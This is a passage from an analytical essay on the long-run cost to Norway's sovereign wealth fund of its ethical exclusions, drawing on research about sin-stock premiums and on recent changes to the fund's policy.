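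Such an extrapolation deserves little weight, because 13 years of returns can't establish a handicap this small. If the effect of the exclusions varied from year to year with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, it would take more than 200 years of data to distinguish an average of 0.04 points from zero. The effect has also changed direction. Gulf News' *COVID-19* reported that the exclusions had raised returns over the previous two years, although they had still lowered the total return since 2006 by 1.3 points.

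The fund's ordinary investment decisions have affected its returns more than its ethical exclusions have. Since 1998 it has beaten its benchmark by 0.24 points a year, six times the measured cost of the exclusions. Its return in single years has ranged from 3.37 points below the benchmark to 4.13 points above it. The benchmark also leaves out the excluded companies, so these differences reflect the managers' other choices.

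### Whether shunned shares earn more

An average that might be due to chance is easier to trust if there is a good reason to expect it. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk proposed one in *The Price of Sin* (2009). They found that pension funds and similar institutions hold fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, and that these "sin stocks" earn higher returns than comparable shares. If many investors shun a company, its shares become cheaper, so those willing to own them earn more for each pound invested. The companies may also face a greater risk of lawsuits, in which case part of the extra return compensates investors for that risk.

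David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi disputed this explanation in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017). They found that the extra return disappears once they allow for sin stocks' high profitability and cautious investment in expansion, which many other successful shares also have. If they are right, a scrupulous investor can get a similar return by buying respectable companies with the same features. This would be an example of Christiano's idea that an agent can find a permitted strategy that works about as well as the forbidden one.

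Evidence from the Norwegian exclusions fits Hong and Kacperczyk's account better. Berle, Jørgensen and Ødegaard (2024) studied companies that the fund had excluded and later readmitted. While excluded, their shares earned 5.6% a year more than the researchers' risk model predicted. Immediately after readmission, the excess was too small to distinguish from zero. These companies may be unusual, since many had reformed, and news of the reforms could have raised their share prices. But even a large premium can cost an investor little. If excluded shares made up 2% of the index and all earned an extra 5.6 points a year, avoiding them would cost about 0.11 points a year.

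Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argue that the premium can't be large, according to Berle, He and Ødegaard's (2025) slides on the fund's exclusions, *Oljefondets etiske ekskluderinger*. Their argument is that investors who don't care about ethics will buy the shunned shares, which raises the price and lowers the return until little of the premium is left. Avoiding the shares would then cost an ethical investor almost nothing, but it would hardly hurt the shunned companies either, because they could still raise money cheaply.

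That argument works best when scrupulous investors are a small part of the market. If they owned half of all wealth, everyone else would have to hold all the shunned assets, and might demand a much higher return. The handicap would then shrink as the scrupulous investors' share fell, so their share would still tend to zero, but extremely slowly. Suppose they start with half of all wealth and a handicap of 0.1 percentage points a year, and the handicap stays proportional to their share. They would still have 31% after 1,000 years and 5% after 10,000, compared with 27% and 0.005% if the handicap were constant.

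### Why the past cost may not continue

The fund's list of exclusions keeps changing. By the end of 2025 it had excluded 65 companies under a coal rule, according to the Norwegian government's *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. Companies can also change in response to exclusion. Ødegaard (2025), in *Ansvarlig forvaltning*, reports that the fund has reversed 14% of its exclusions, most often because a company changed its products or gave up the activity.

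A few decisions could now matter far more than the whole earlier list. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reported in October 2026 that ten companies, mostly American technology giants, account for over 20% of the value of the fund's shares. If the fund excluded companies worth a fifth of its portfolio and they outperformed the rest by two points a year, the handicap would be 0.4 points, enough to halve the fund's odds in 173 years. If they underperformed by as much, the exclusions would raise its odds at the same rate.

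The fund might also drop its ethical exclusions. After it sold its shares in Caterpillar over the use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank, the American government protested, and Norway's parliament paused ethical divestments in November 2025. *Förslaget*, in Dagens PS, reports that a commission has since recommended letting the fund invest in makers of nuclear weapons. Dropping the exclusions might protect the fund's wealth, but the values behind them would immediately stop governing how that wealth is used, instead of losing influence over thousands of years.

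The government's spending affects the fund's size much more than any of these exclusions. The fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's public budget, under a guideline that lets the government spend roughly 3% of the fund's value each year. Raising that rate from 3% to 3.04% would reduce the fund's odds as fast as its ethical exclusions did between 2006 and 2018.
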